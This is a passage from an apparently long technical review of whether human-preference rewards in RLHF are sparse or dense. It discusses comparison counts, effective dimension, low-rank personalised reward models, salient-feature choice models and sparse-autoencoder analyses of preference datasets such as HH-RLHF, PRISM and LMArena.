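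In RLHF, the distinction between representing a value and pursuing it is mainly one between the reward model and the policy. A reward model can score answers accurately while the policy trained on it learns a different goal that earned the same scores. This is a serious problem, but more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't necessarily solve it. It also doesn't refute the claim that pretraining reduces the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward.

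A better reason to doubt that claim is that other concepts closely resemble the right one. For example, "what a thoughtful person would approve of" and "what sounds convincing to an annotator" agree about most pairs of answers. If they disagree about one pair in a thousand, a developer who samples pairs at random needs a thousand comparisons, on average, to find one that could distinguish them. Arbital makes the same point about labelled data in general, which may not include the distinctions needed to settle every part of a complex value.

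### The illusion of sparsity

Statisticians can investigate density without first settling what people value, by fitting a model that allows for both sparse and dense answers and seeing which the data support. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) did this for six well-known economic datasets in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, and found that the data generally did not support sparse models.

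Giannone and colleagues use a linear model. Each predictor has a non-zero coefficient with probability q, and the non-zero coefficients follow a bell curve whose width the researchers also estimate. A narrow curve keeps a predictor in the model but pulls its coefficient toward zero, which is called shrinkage. The method can therefore avoid overfitting by either dropping predictors or shrinking their coefficients. Before seeing the data, the researchers treated every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, puts more weight on values of q that predict well.

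| Outcome to predict | Candidate predictors | Observations | Posterior for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Economic growth by country | 60 | 90 countries | Favours including all |
| US equity premium | 16 | 68 years | Peaks at 1, but nearly flat |
| Returns on US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Concentrated near 0 |
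| US court rulings on property seizures | 138 | 312 | Favours including all |

Only the murder-rate data clearly favoured a sparse model. One predictor, the square of income, appeared in 65% of the models drawn from that posterior, and nearly all the others appeared rarely. For industrial production, a q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors, but many different sets of predictors performed about equally well, and no predictor was consistently absent. Some predictors did start to stand out among models with very low q, so an analyst who assumed sparsity from the start would have found a clearer pattern than the data supported.

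Giannone and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out data. For economic growth, they fitted the model to a random half of the countries, predicted the other half and repeated this 100 times. Models limited to five or ten predictors were generally less accurate than an average over models of all sizes, with murder rates again the exception. The single best small model was usually less accurate than an average over small models.

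Their simulations show that an L1 penalty can make a dense model look sparse. They generated 200 observations with 100 correlated predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had non-zero coefficients. The lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, estimated the number of non-zero coefficients reasonably well only when few predictors mattered and the outcome was fairly predictable. When all 100 mattered, each had a small effect, and the lasso set many of their coefficients to zero even though together they had considerable predictive power. Their own method usually recovered the right proportion of non-zero coefficients, but when the predictors explained only 5% of the variation, it too tended to make the model look sparser than it was.

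Applying these findings to human preferences requires extrapolation, since none of the six datasets records people comparing texts. The method can also mistake a sparse truth for a dense one if a few relevant predictors are closely correlated with many irrelevant ones. Giannone and colleagues point out that, for any model, someone can construct new predictors afterwards that make it sparse, so asking whether a model is sparse only makes sense for a list of predictors chosen in advance. The study is useful here mainly as a warning, since several of its problems looked suited to a short list of predictors but most of those were not.

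### Why a sparse model can predict well anyway

Leaving out a feature that affects the reward can reduce a reward model's error if the feature's weight is too small to estimate well. If features are independent and scaled so that each has a mean squared difference of 1 between compared responses, leaving out a feature with weight θ adds θ² to the squared error. Estimating the weight from n comparisons instead adds sampling noise of at least 4/n under the Bradley-Terry model, because a comparison carries limited information even when both responses are equally likely to be chosen. With 800 comparisons the noise is at least 0.005, so setting any weight smaller than about 0.07 to zero adds less error than estimating it.

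A thousand features with weights of 0.05 all fall below that threshold, yet together they contribute 2.5 to the mean squared reward difference, more than a single feature with a weight of 1.5. Setting the small weights to zero loses this information, but shrinking them can preserve some of it. Less is lost when features are correlated. For example, if long answers also tend to have lists, a weight on length captures part of the effect of lists.

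The missing features don't affect accuracy on held-out pairs much either. Suppose true reward differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a sparse reward captures 80% of their variance. Predictions based on the true reward would match about 67% of people's choices, and predictions based on the sparse reward would match about 65%. The gap is small because the two rewards mostly differ in which response they rank higher when the responses are nearly tied, and people choose almost at random in those cases anyway.

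### What a dense reward costs

A short calculation shows how many comparisons it takes to learn a dense reward. It assumes that the jth largest weight is j^(−a), so a smaller a means that the weights fall more slowly and the reward is denser. The features are again independent and equally variable. A developer who knows the order of the weights fits the m largest and sets the rest to zero.

The fitted weights contribute an error of about m/n, as in the standard rate. The omitted ones contribute the sum of their squares:

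(m+1)^(−2a) + (m+2)^(−2a) + … ≈ m^(1−2a) / (2a − 1)

This sum is finite only if a is greater than 1/2. Without the constants, the total is

error ≈ m/n + m^(1−2a)

Fitting one more feature adds 1/n to the first term and removes about m^(−2a) from the omitted sum. This is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens at m = n^(1/(2a)). Substituting that value gives

best error ≈ n^(−1 + 1/(2a))

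For a = 1, the developer should fit about √n features. With 10,000 comparisons, that is 100 features, and the error is 100/10,000 + 1/100, or 0.02. Halving the error to 0.01 takes 40,000 comparisons and 200 features, which is four times as much data. A reward with exactly k non-zero weights needs only twice as much, because k stays fixed as n grows. With a dense reward, the developer fits more features as n grows, so part of the new data goes toward learning them.

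| a | Share of reward variance in the ten largest weights | Features worth fitting at n = 10,000 | Best error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 76% | 464 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1 | 94% | 100 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 2 | 99.97% | 10 | n^(−3/4) | 2.5 times |
| Exactly k non-zero weights | depends on k | k | n^(−1) | 2 times |

At a = 1, ten features account for 94% of the variance, which many people would call sparse, but the remaining 6% is enough to double the data needed for each halving of the error. A developer can therefore treat this case as sparse only if a rough reward is enough.

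The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes less noise than the Bradley-Terry model, where the noise is at least 4/n per weight. Using that figure reduces the number of features worth fitting at 10,000 comparisons from 100 to about 50. The calculation also assumes the developer knows which features have the largest weights. Finding them takes more data, as with exact sparsity, and the logarithmic factor ln(d/k) is about 3 for 100 features out of 2,048.

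The power law also has to end at some point, because a real list of features is finite. With 2,048 features and a = 1, every feature becomes worth fitting at about 4.2 million comparisons, and beyond that the error falls as d/n. Data-scaling curves can help to estimate a for human preferences.

### Effective dimension

So far the features have varied independently and by the same amount. But real answers from one language model tend to resemble one another, and their features often change together. A dense reward can then be learned from little preference data, as the work on sparse bandits suggested.

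Effective dimension measures how many combinations of weights the comparisons really test. Let λ_j be the mean squared difference between compared responses along the j-th independent direction, and let λ be the strength of a penalty on squared weights. Then

d_eff = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ) + λ₂/(λ₂ + λ) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + λ)

A direction with much more variation than λ adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension, d_eff, and a direction with much less adds nearly 0. Suppose λ is 1/10,000, a natural choice for 10,000 comparisons. If all 2,048 directions have a variance of 1, the effective dimension is 2,048. If the variance falls as 1/j², it is about 150. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, it is about 13. The error is of order d_eff/n, plus a term for the penalty that stays small as long as the weight vector isn't too long. This holds however many weights are non-zero.

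*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to preference learning. It bounds how far a learned policy falls short of the best one, using effective dimension in place of the number of features. When the variation falls exponentially across directions, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as with a finite number of directions. The shortfall shrinks more slowly when the variation falls only as a power of the rank. Both results assume that the people who generated the data behaved almost optimally. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a bound on the human feedback needed that grows polynomially with d, the full number of features. Such a bound can greatly overstate the data needed when responses vary in only a few ways.

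Effective dimension also makes it harder to infer density from how fast a reward model learns. Suppose every weight equals 1, but the variance of feature j is 1/j². Each feature then contributes as much to reward differences as it did in the a = 1 calculation, where the weights fell steeply and the variances were equal. The error therefore shrinks at the same rate in both cases.

The savings apply only to responses like those in the data. Suppose that in every apple-tree comparison, the longer answer is also the correct one, has a list and is warmer in tone, always in the same proportions. The four weights then act as one, and a hundred or so comparisons can give a fair estimate of their sum. But as with near-duplicate features, the comparisons can't determine how to divide that sum among the four weights, so the learned reward would have no sound basis for scoring a long, warm answer that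 names the wrong season.

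## Views in between: few directions, or few features at a time

The arguments so far concern one reward, with the same feature weights for every person and prompt. But people often disagree about which of two answers is better, and someone who wants a warm reply to bad news may not care about warmth in a recipe. Some researchers let the weights vary between people, but build everyone's weights from a few shared directions. Others let only a few features matter in each comparison, but allow those features to change from one comparison to the next. In both cases, the reward can use every feature overall and still have a simple structure.

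### A few directions shared by many people

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each person u a reward of the form

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer of an existing reward model. The K columns of V are the shared directions, like the two in the apple-tree example, and the K numbers in w_u set how much of each goes into person u's reward. In LoRe these numbers can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's reward is a weighted average of K basic rewards.

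Bose and colleagues fit V and everyone's w_u together by maximizing the probability of all the recorded choices. They then freeze V and fit only w_u for each new person. By the standard rate, the error in a new person's reward is of order K/n instead of 4,096/n, so with five directions (K = 5), the same accuracy takes about 1/800 as many comparisons.

Five comparisons are still too few for five directions, because the sampling noise is at least 4/n per independent direction, which is large when n is 5. A handful of comparisons works best when people fall into distinct types. Telling ten equally likely types apart takes at least four yes-or-no answers if nobody makes mistakes, and somewhat more if they do.

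Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use facts about the person instead of a fitted w_u. Their method, LoCo-RLHF, models the reward as xᵀ Θ φ, where x holds d_x facts about the person, such as age and education, and φ holds d_φ features of the prompt and response. The matrix Θ has one weight for each pair of a fact and a feature, so 50 facts and 2,048 features give 102,400 weights. If Θ has rank r, about (d_x + d_φ)r numbers can specify it, or 10,490 when r is 5.

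Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters divided by n, so the same guarantee takes about a tenth as many comparisons as the full matrix would need. The model still has five times as many parameters as one common reward over 2,048 features, and the analysis assumes a starting estimate fairly close to the true Θ. A new person has to supply only the facts and no comparisons, but two people with the same facts get the same reward even if they want different things.

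The shared structure can also be outside the last layer. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a network by adding the product of two thin matrices to its frozen original weights. They share one matrix among everyone and fit the other to each person. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, their reward model based on Llama-3 8B predicted 74.65% of choices, against 73.25% for the best earlier method they report. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. Their guarantee includes an extra error term that depends on how much people's preferences differ. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also describes an individual's reward as a combination of general reward features.

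Under a single sparse reward, disagreement between two people about the same pair is noise. If rewards are low-rank, the disagreement should have a pattern, and a person's earlier choices should help predict their later ones better than the common reward does.

### How many directions the data support

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward shared by everyone and fitted to the same hidden features. The accuracies below are averages over people whose comparisons helped train V and people new to the model.

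| Data | People | Common reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | Simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | Simulated | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training participant | Real | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training participant | Real | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, about 4 examples per person | Real | 62.5% | 71.0% |

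The PersonalLLM results show that the method works when its assumption holds. Each simulated person's reward was a blend of scores from ten existing reward models, so ten directions were enough by construction. The simulated people also compared only the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

On Reddit, LoRe's advantage fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 when each of the 20 training participants supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. Some of the initial advantage may therefore have come from a poor estimate of the common reward, which had 4,096 weights and only 2,000 comparisons, rather than from real differences between people. Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose K, the number of directions, from between 2 and 50. They don't report which values they chose, so the results don't show how many directions people's rewards need.

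LoRe's largest gain on data from real people was on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in LoRe's released code. It passed the chosen response to the model as ordinary text and the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward could tell them apart by punctuation. Fixing this cut LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the published accuracies to this bug, based on correspondence with LoRe's developers. The published accuracy was 71%, far below 98%, so it is unclear how much the bug inflated it. Still, the PRISM result is no longer good evidence for low-rank rewards.

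Reward Basis Decomposition writes each person's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, the sum of a shared part w̄ and a personal part δ_u. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward, so the difference in accuracy between this version and the full model measures how much the personal parts add. Weights can be negative, so the method can represent one person liking exactly what another dislikes.

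The main test used 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model, and using 20 directions instead of one added nothing measurable. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the common reward accounted for the entire improvement.

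Eldagla and colleagues then looked for reasons the method might have missed individual differences. Removing the penalty on the personal parts didn't help, and neither did keeping only the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new people, the common reward alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding a personal part fitted to five comparisons lowered this to 65.4%, and with 50 comparisons accuracy was still only 66.1%. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

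The method did find differences that the researchers had built into the data. In a simulated group of 60 people with conflicting tastes, each person's own direction predicted 91% of choices on one data split, while a common direction predicted 52%. Accuracy stopped improving at four directions. The researchers also gave two groups of PRISM users opposite preferences along one direction, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person.

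But these preferences were strong and directly opposed, and in the simulated group one direction with positive and negative weights already reached 89%. The tests could easily miss weaker differences. Suppose true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier calculation about missing features, and personal taste accounts for 5% of their variance. Recovering the personal part perfectly would then raise accuracy by only about half a point. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their tests don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the hidden features encode differently. Their result is strong evidence against large, easily learned individual differences in these two datasets, but only weak evidence about small ones.

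A reward with one direction can still be dense. Eldagla and colleagues compared the common direction with eleven named concepts, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Seven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness, fluency and formatting, aligned with it more than expected by chance, but none had a cosine above 0.08, so no single concept on the list comes close to accounting for the reward.

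The exact weights were also poorly determined. When the researchers fitted the common direction separately to each half of a group of 941 people, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Yet their scores correlated at 0.92, and they predicted choices almost equally well.

### Directions from principal components

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) find directions without fitting a reward. They take about 550,000 comparisons and subtract the hidden features of each rejected response from those of the chosen one. They then compute the principal components, the independent directions along which these differences vary most. Each component serves as a candidate reward, and a few examples from a new user determine how to combine them.

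In their tests, the "users" are attributes such as humour and scientific rigour, not people. With five examples per attribute and features from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the combined components reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for a single trained reward. Performance levelled off at about 100 components.

The number 100 is weak evidence of how many directions human preferences have. A combination of random directions achieved nearly three quarters of the gain in the same test, reaching 84.8%, so much of the benefit came from having many directions to choose from. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best random directions achieved only about a third of the gain, which is better evidence that the principal components themselves are useful.

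The mathematical argument for the method is weak. Luo and colleagues approximate 1 − σ(v) near zero as 1/2 + cv, where c is an unspecified constant, and conclude that the best weight vector should resemble a principal component. But c is −1/4, and when c is negative, the only solution to their final equation is a weight vector of zero. Their derivation also centres the differences between chosen and rejected responses, which removes the average difference, the most direct sign of what people prefer. Principal components describe how responses vary, which affects the effective dimension of the data, but a feature that seldom differs between responses can still have a large weight in the true reward.

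### A few features in each comparison

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different kind of simple choice rule, called elimination by aspects. A person choosing among several options randomly picks an aspect that only some of them have, with more heavily weighted aspects more likely to be picked. The person discards every option without that aspect and repeats the process until one option is left. Take-the-best, in contrast, always considers cues in the same order.

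With two options, one aspect settles the choice. Suppose the longer apple-tree answer has the aspects "correct" (weight 6), "detailed" (1) and "has a list" (1), and the other has only "warm" (2). The longer answer wins if any of its three aspects comes up, so it gets 8/10 of the votes. Because this share depends on all four aspects, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to many such votes on varied pairs would look dense, even though each vote depends on only one aspect and nobody weighed one against another.

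Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, make the choice of features depend on the pair. They assume that people look at whatever stands out, meaning the t features on which the two items differ most:

P(A beats B) = σ( sum of w_f · (A_f − B_f) over the t features with the largest gaps )

When t equals d, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with features. When t is smaller, people still have one complete ranking based on every feature, but a comparison of two items reveals only part of that ranking.

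This model allows a pattern that no single fixed reward, sparse or dense, can produce. Under a fixed reward, if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Bower and Balzano give a counterexample from a study in which people judged which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B in 100% of votes and B beat C in 67%, but A beat C in only 70%. The pairs had about 55 votes each on average, so a shortfall that large is unlikely to be chance. The rule failed in 17 of 48 sets of three districts, though some of those failures could be noise.

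Differences between people could also explain the counterexample. If a third of people rank C above A above B, and the rest rank A above B above C, then 100% of the pooled votes favor A over B, 67% favor B over C, and 67% favor A over C. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated judgments from the same people, because the salient-feature model predicts violations within one person's choices, while a model with a fixed reward for each person doesn't.

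Bower and Balzano also bound the number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights, assuming the features behind each choice are known. If certain properties of the data stay bounded as the number of features, d, grows, then on the order of d·log(d) comparisons are enough. If each choice depends on exactly one feature, and every feature decides an equal share of pairs, the number that is enough rises to the order of d²·log(d). For 2,048 features, d² alone is about 4.2 million.

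The extra factor of d arises because each feature decides only roughly n/d of the comparisons. The squared error in its weight is therefore of order d/n, and the errors over all d weights add up to d²/n. Predicting more comparisons of the same kind is easier, because each prediction uses only one weight and so has a squared error of order d/n, as with an ordinary dense reward. Attending to few features at a time therefore doesn't reduce the data needed in the way that Yao and colleagues prove a fixed sparse reward does, and it makes the complete reward much harder to recover.

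More data also doesn't help when the assumed model is wrong. In a simulation with ten features where each choice depended on one of them, Bower and Balzano fitted the salient-feature model and the ordinary model to between 100 and 51,200 comparisons. As comparisons were added, the salient-feature model's error kept falling, but the ordinary model's didn't improve.

Results on human judgments are mixed. On the district data, the researchers trained on 5,150 comparisons and tested how well the estimated rankings matched people's full rankings. The salient-feature model did better than the ordinary one on six of seven test sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.21. It had an extra setting, t, which they tuned on separate data. On eight shoe-comparison tests, the two models were within about two percentage points of each other. The ordinary one was slightly ahead on four,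 tied on three and behind on one. The shoe questions named the attribute to judge, such as comfort, so people's attention may have shifted less. Neither dataset involves people comparing texts.

### Sparse in every context, dense overall

The prompt can also change which features matter. The invented weights below use the five features from the apple-tree example.

| Feature | Gardening question | Condolence note | Dangerous request | Packing list |
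|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Correct | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bulleted list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Warm tone | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

For each kind of prompt, at most two features matter, but each of the five matters for at least one kind. Refusal lowers the reward on gardening questions and raises it on dangerous requests. If the two are equally common in the data, a model with a single weight for refusal may set it near zero, and an L1 penalty could remove the feature altogether. A separate feature for "refusal of a dangerous request" could avoid this problem. A language model's hidden layer may well contain such features, because it depends on the prompt as well as the response.

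Suppose there are 2,048 features, a realistic number, and 20 of them matter for each kind of prompt. If 100 kinds of prompt use separate sets of features, then 2,000 features matter for some kind of prompt, and the reward as a whole is almost fully dense.

This kind of sparsity saves comparisons over a single dense reward only if there are few enough kinds of prompt. Ignoring constants, the term k·ln(d/k) is about 93 for one kind of prompt. Learning ten kinds separately brings the total to about 930, less than half the 2,048 for a single dense reward, but the advantage disappears at about 22 kinds. At 100 kinds the total is about 9,300, compared with 204,800 for learning a separate dense reward for each kind, which is the fairer comparison if the weights change with the prompt. Kinds of prompt that share features would need less data, but a developer who doesn't know which kind each prompt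 belongs to would need more.

Rubrics that list the criteria for each prompt, and counts of the sparse-autoencoder features active in each pair, can help show how few features are involved at once. If one fixed sparse reward underlies people's choices, adding new kinds of prompt to the pooled data shouldn't change the number of features that matter. If the sparsity instead depends on context, that number should grow as the prompts become more varied, and a reward model trained only on gardening questions should look much sparser than one trained on the same number of comparisons from every kind of prompt.

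## How much of recorded human preference a few features explain

If a few features drive people's choices, a model limited to those features should predict the choices nearly as well as an unrestricted reward model. Researchers first tested this with features they had listed in advance. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on about two dozen features, such as truthfulness, relevance and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted about 71% of held-out choices, close to the roughly 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

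This is good evidence that a short, readable list of features can predict much of human preference. But deciding which of two responses is more truthful takes a capable language model, so much of the complexity is in judging the features, as it would be with a single feature called "good answer". A list written in advance can also miss things nobody thought of.

### Learning the features from the responses

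*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by learning the features with a sparse autoencoder. An embedding model first turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a vector that describes how the two differ, but a person couldn't interpret it.

In the autoencoder, an encoder converts the 1,536 differences into 32 candidate features and sets most of them to zero, leaving an average of four per pair. A decoder then reconstructs the differences from the remaining features, and training reduces the reconstruction error. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means that the feature doesn't distinguish them. Training uses the responses but not the votes, so the features describe how responses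 differ, whether or not people care about those differences.

To find out what a feature means, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask for a short description, such as "uses emojis". To test the description, they have a smaller model judge which response fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. They keep only features whose fidelity is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

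On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed with the autoencoder, compared with only 4.9 with principal components. Average fidelity with the autoencoder was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for only about 11% of the variance in its feature. The names are therefore rough guides to what the features measure.

The last step uses the votes. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A beats B) = σ( α + β·z + γ·ℓ )

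where z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. Without the length term, a feature that tends to come with long answers would get credit for their length. They report each effect as a change in win rate. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points and Markdown formatting raises it by 19.

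### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues measured how much the features explain together by fitting a logistic regression on the sparse features and comparing its predictions with those of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. They scored both by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

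The sparse features reached a mean AUC of 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for the reward model. The table's third column shows results for a logistic regression on all 1,536 embedding differences, and the last two compare the sparse features with the reward model.

| Dataset | Sparse features | All embedding differences | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance | Rough share of its explained variance |
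|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% | 86% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% | 60% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% | 50% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% | 10% |

The shares of the gain average 67%. On the same scale, the sparse features achieve 84% of the gain from the full embeddings.

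These percentages make the features look more complete than they are, because AUC is not proportional to explained variance. Suppose each choice depends on a noisy preference, and that this preference and the model's score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin( ρ/√2 )

The features' AUC of 0.672 corresponds to a ρ of 0.38, and the reward model's 0.766 corresponds to 0.57. Squaring these shows that the features explain 14% of the variance in the noisy preference and the reward model explains 33%, so the features explain about 43% as much as the reward model. Applying the formula to each dataset gives the last column of the table, which averages about 50%. The normal assumption is only approximate, but the direction of the correction doesn't depend much on it.

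A few features explain nearly everything the reward model can predict on LMArena, but very little of what it can predict on HH-RLHF. The average of 67% describes neither dataset well, and it would change with a different mix of datasets.

A predictor could also be more accurate than this reward model. Movva and colleagues tried an 8-billion-parameter version, which generally did no better. On Community Alignment, for example, it predicted 68.7% of choices, compared with 68.6% for the smaller one. This suggests that model size isn't the main limit, though more comparisons could still raise the reward model's accuracy and so lower the features' share.

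### What the features miss

The sparse features leave about a third of the reward model's gain over chance unexplained. In the table, the mean AUC falls by 0.094 between the reward model and the sparse features. About two thirds of that drop, 0.063, comes from replacing the reward model with a regression on the full embeddings, which can already use 1,536 numbers. Reducing those numbers to a few features lowers it by only another 0.030, which suggests that most of the unexplained gain does not come from many small features.

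So most of the missing signal is information that a linear rule can't extract from these embeddings. It could be many small considerations or a single large one. Correctness is an obvious candidate for a large one, because an answer that names the right season for pruning can have almost the same embedding as one that names the wrong season.

Movva and colleagues filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because, they note, correctness may dominate people's choices there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the prompts where the case for a sparse reward may be strongest.

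The standard version of the method embeds only the responses. Adding terms for how each response interacts with its prompt raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average gain across datasets was under 0.01. The larger gain on HH-RLHF makes sense because the dataset mixes harmless prompts with requests for help with crimes, so which response people prefer can depend on the prompt.

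The earlier regression by Sharma and colleagues performed nearly as well as a large reward model on HH-RLHF comparisons, whereas the sparse features recover only 30% of the gain. The two studies used different subsets and different reward models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But GPT-4 judged the features in the earlier regression after reading each prompt, which would let it recognise a truthful or relevant answer that a response embedding doesn't identify. If that explains the difference, HH-RLHF preferences may depend on a moderate number of readable features that are hard to find in embeddings.

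Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF comparisons and gave each one four interpretable features in addition to the text: response length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.10 for every model. For the best model, they also report how much each feature added separately.

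| Inputs | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

If these results hold up, four simple measurements carry a lot of information about preferences. But every model in the table also uses the text, and the formula includes interactions between the four measurements and the text features. The study doesn't test how well the four measurements predict preferences on their own, so it can't show that the reward is sparse.

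There are also reasons to replicate this result. A language model can already detect a response's length, toxicity and refusals from its text, so it is surprising that supplying them separately helps this much. Adding length alone raised accuracy by three points, even though the preferred responses were only 16 characters longer on average, out of about 950. The best augmented model, with about 435 million parameters, also has a higher AUC than the 0.789 that Movva and colleagues got from a 3-billion-parameter reward model, although they filtered the data differently.

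### Four features, ten or thirty-two

Movva and colleagues set the average number of active features per pair to four, so that number doesn't estimate how many considerations people use. They report that allowing more features, either in total or per pair, made the features more redundant and barely improved predictions. In one test, raising the total from 16 to as many as 128 didn't improve AUC. This suggests that a fairly short list of features is enough to predict preferences about as well as a longer one, but only among the differences that the embeddings record.

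*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier workshop paper on the method, found a lower count, with five to ten concepts accounting for much of the signal that embeddings could predict across six datasets. This result is also compatible with a dense reward, because small weights outside the top ten can still greatly increase the data needed, as in the earlier power-law calculation.

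Counting statistically significant features gives a larger number. Movva and colleagues took the ten most predictive features in each of five datasets and fitted each set of ten together. Of the 50 features, 47 remained significant, so most weren't duplicates of stronger ones. For each dataset, they also fitted the top ten together with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model proposes reasons for people's choices. Of these 100 candidates, 55 were significant, or about 11 per dataset.

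These counts suggest that a typical dataset contains at least ten or so distinguishable preferences. If two or three features had determined nearly every choice, most of the others should not have been significant. But the counts are not estimates of k either, because a large dataset can make a very small effect significant.

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred a response. These explanations, which the autoencoder wasn't trained on, provide a way to check the features without predicting votes. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 explanations with the four active features for each pair of responses. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

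The match rate for inactive features is high partly because some features are very general, such as giving direct and practical suggestions. The judge also ignored direction, so a feature counted as a match if the annotator mentioned it at all. The difference of 27 points is therefore better evidence than the 60.4%. It shows that the features often pick out something annotators noticed. About 40% of explanations mention none of the active features, but some of those mismatches may occur because people's explanations can be incomplete or wrong.

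### Different features in different datasets

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, and most of the preferences they found were specific to one dataset. Only direct, relevant answers and structured formatting predicted choices consistently. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF annotators tend to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content.

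One would expect this if rewards are sparse in each context but dense overall. But the datasets also differ in who voted and in how developers produced the responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. The lists also leave out any feature that rarely differs between paired responses.

Movva and colleagues also used the method to find a personal difference in Community Alignment, the dataset in which Eldagla and colleagues gained less than 0.1 points of accuracy from personal weights. Most annotators prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. They let the weight on this feature vary between annotators and fitted it to 1 to 16 conversations from each. The improvement in AUC on other conversations grew with the number used for fitting and reached 1.1% at 16. The gain is small, but it suggests that limiting the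 personal part of a reward to one well-chosen feature can reveal a difference that is missed in a search across thousands of hidden features.

### Reward models built from autoencoder features

Movva and colleagues use sparse features to explain existing datasets. Other researchers build such features into the reward model, which shows how many features a working reward model uses when it is designed to be readable.

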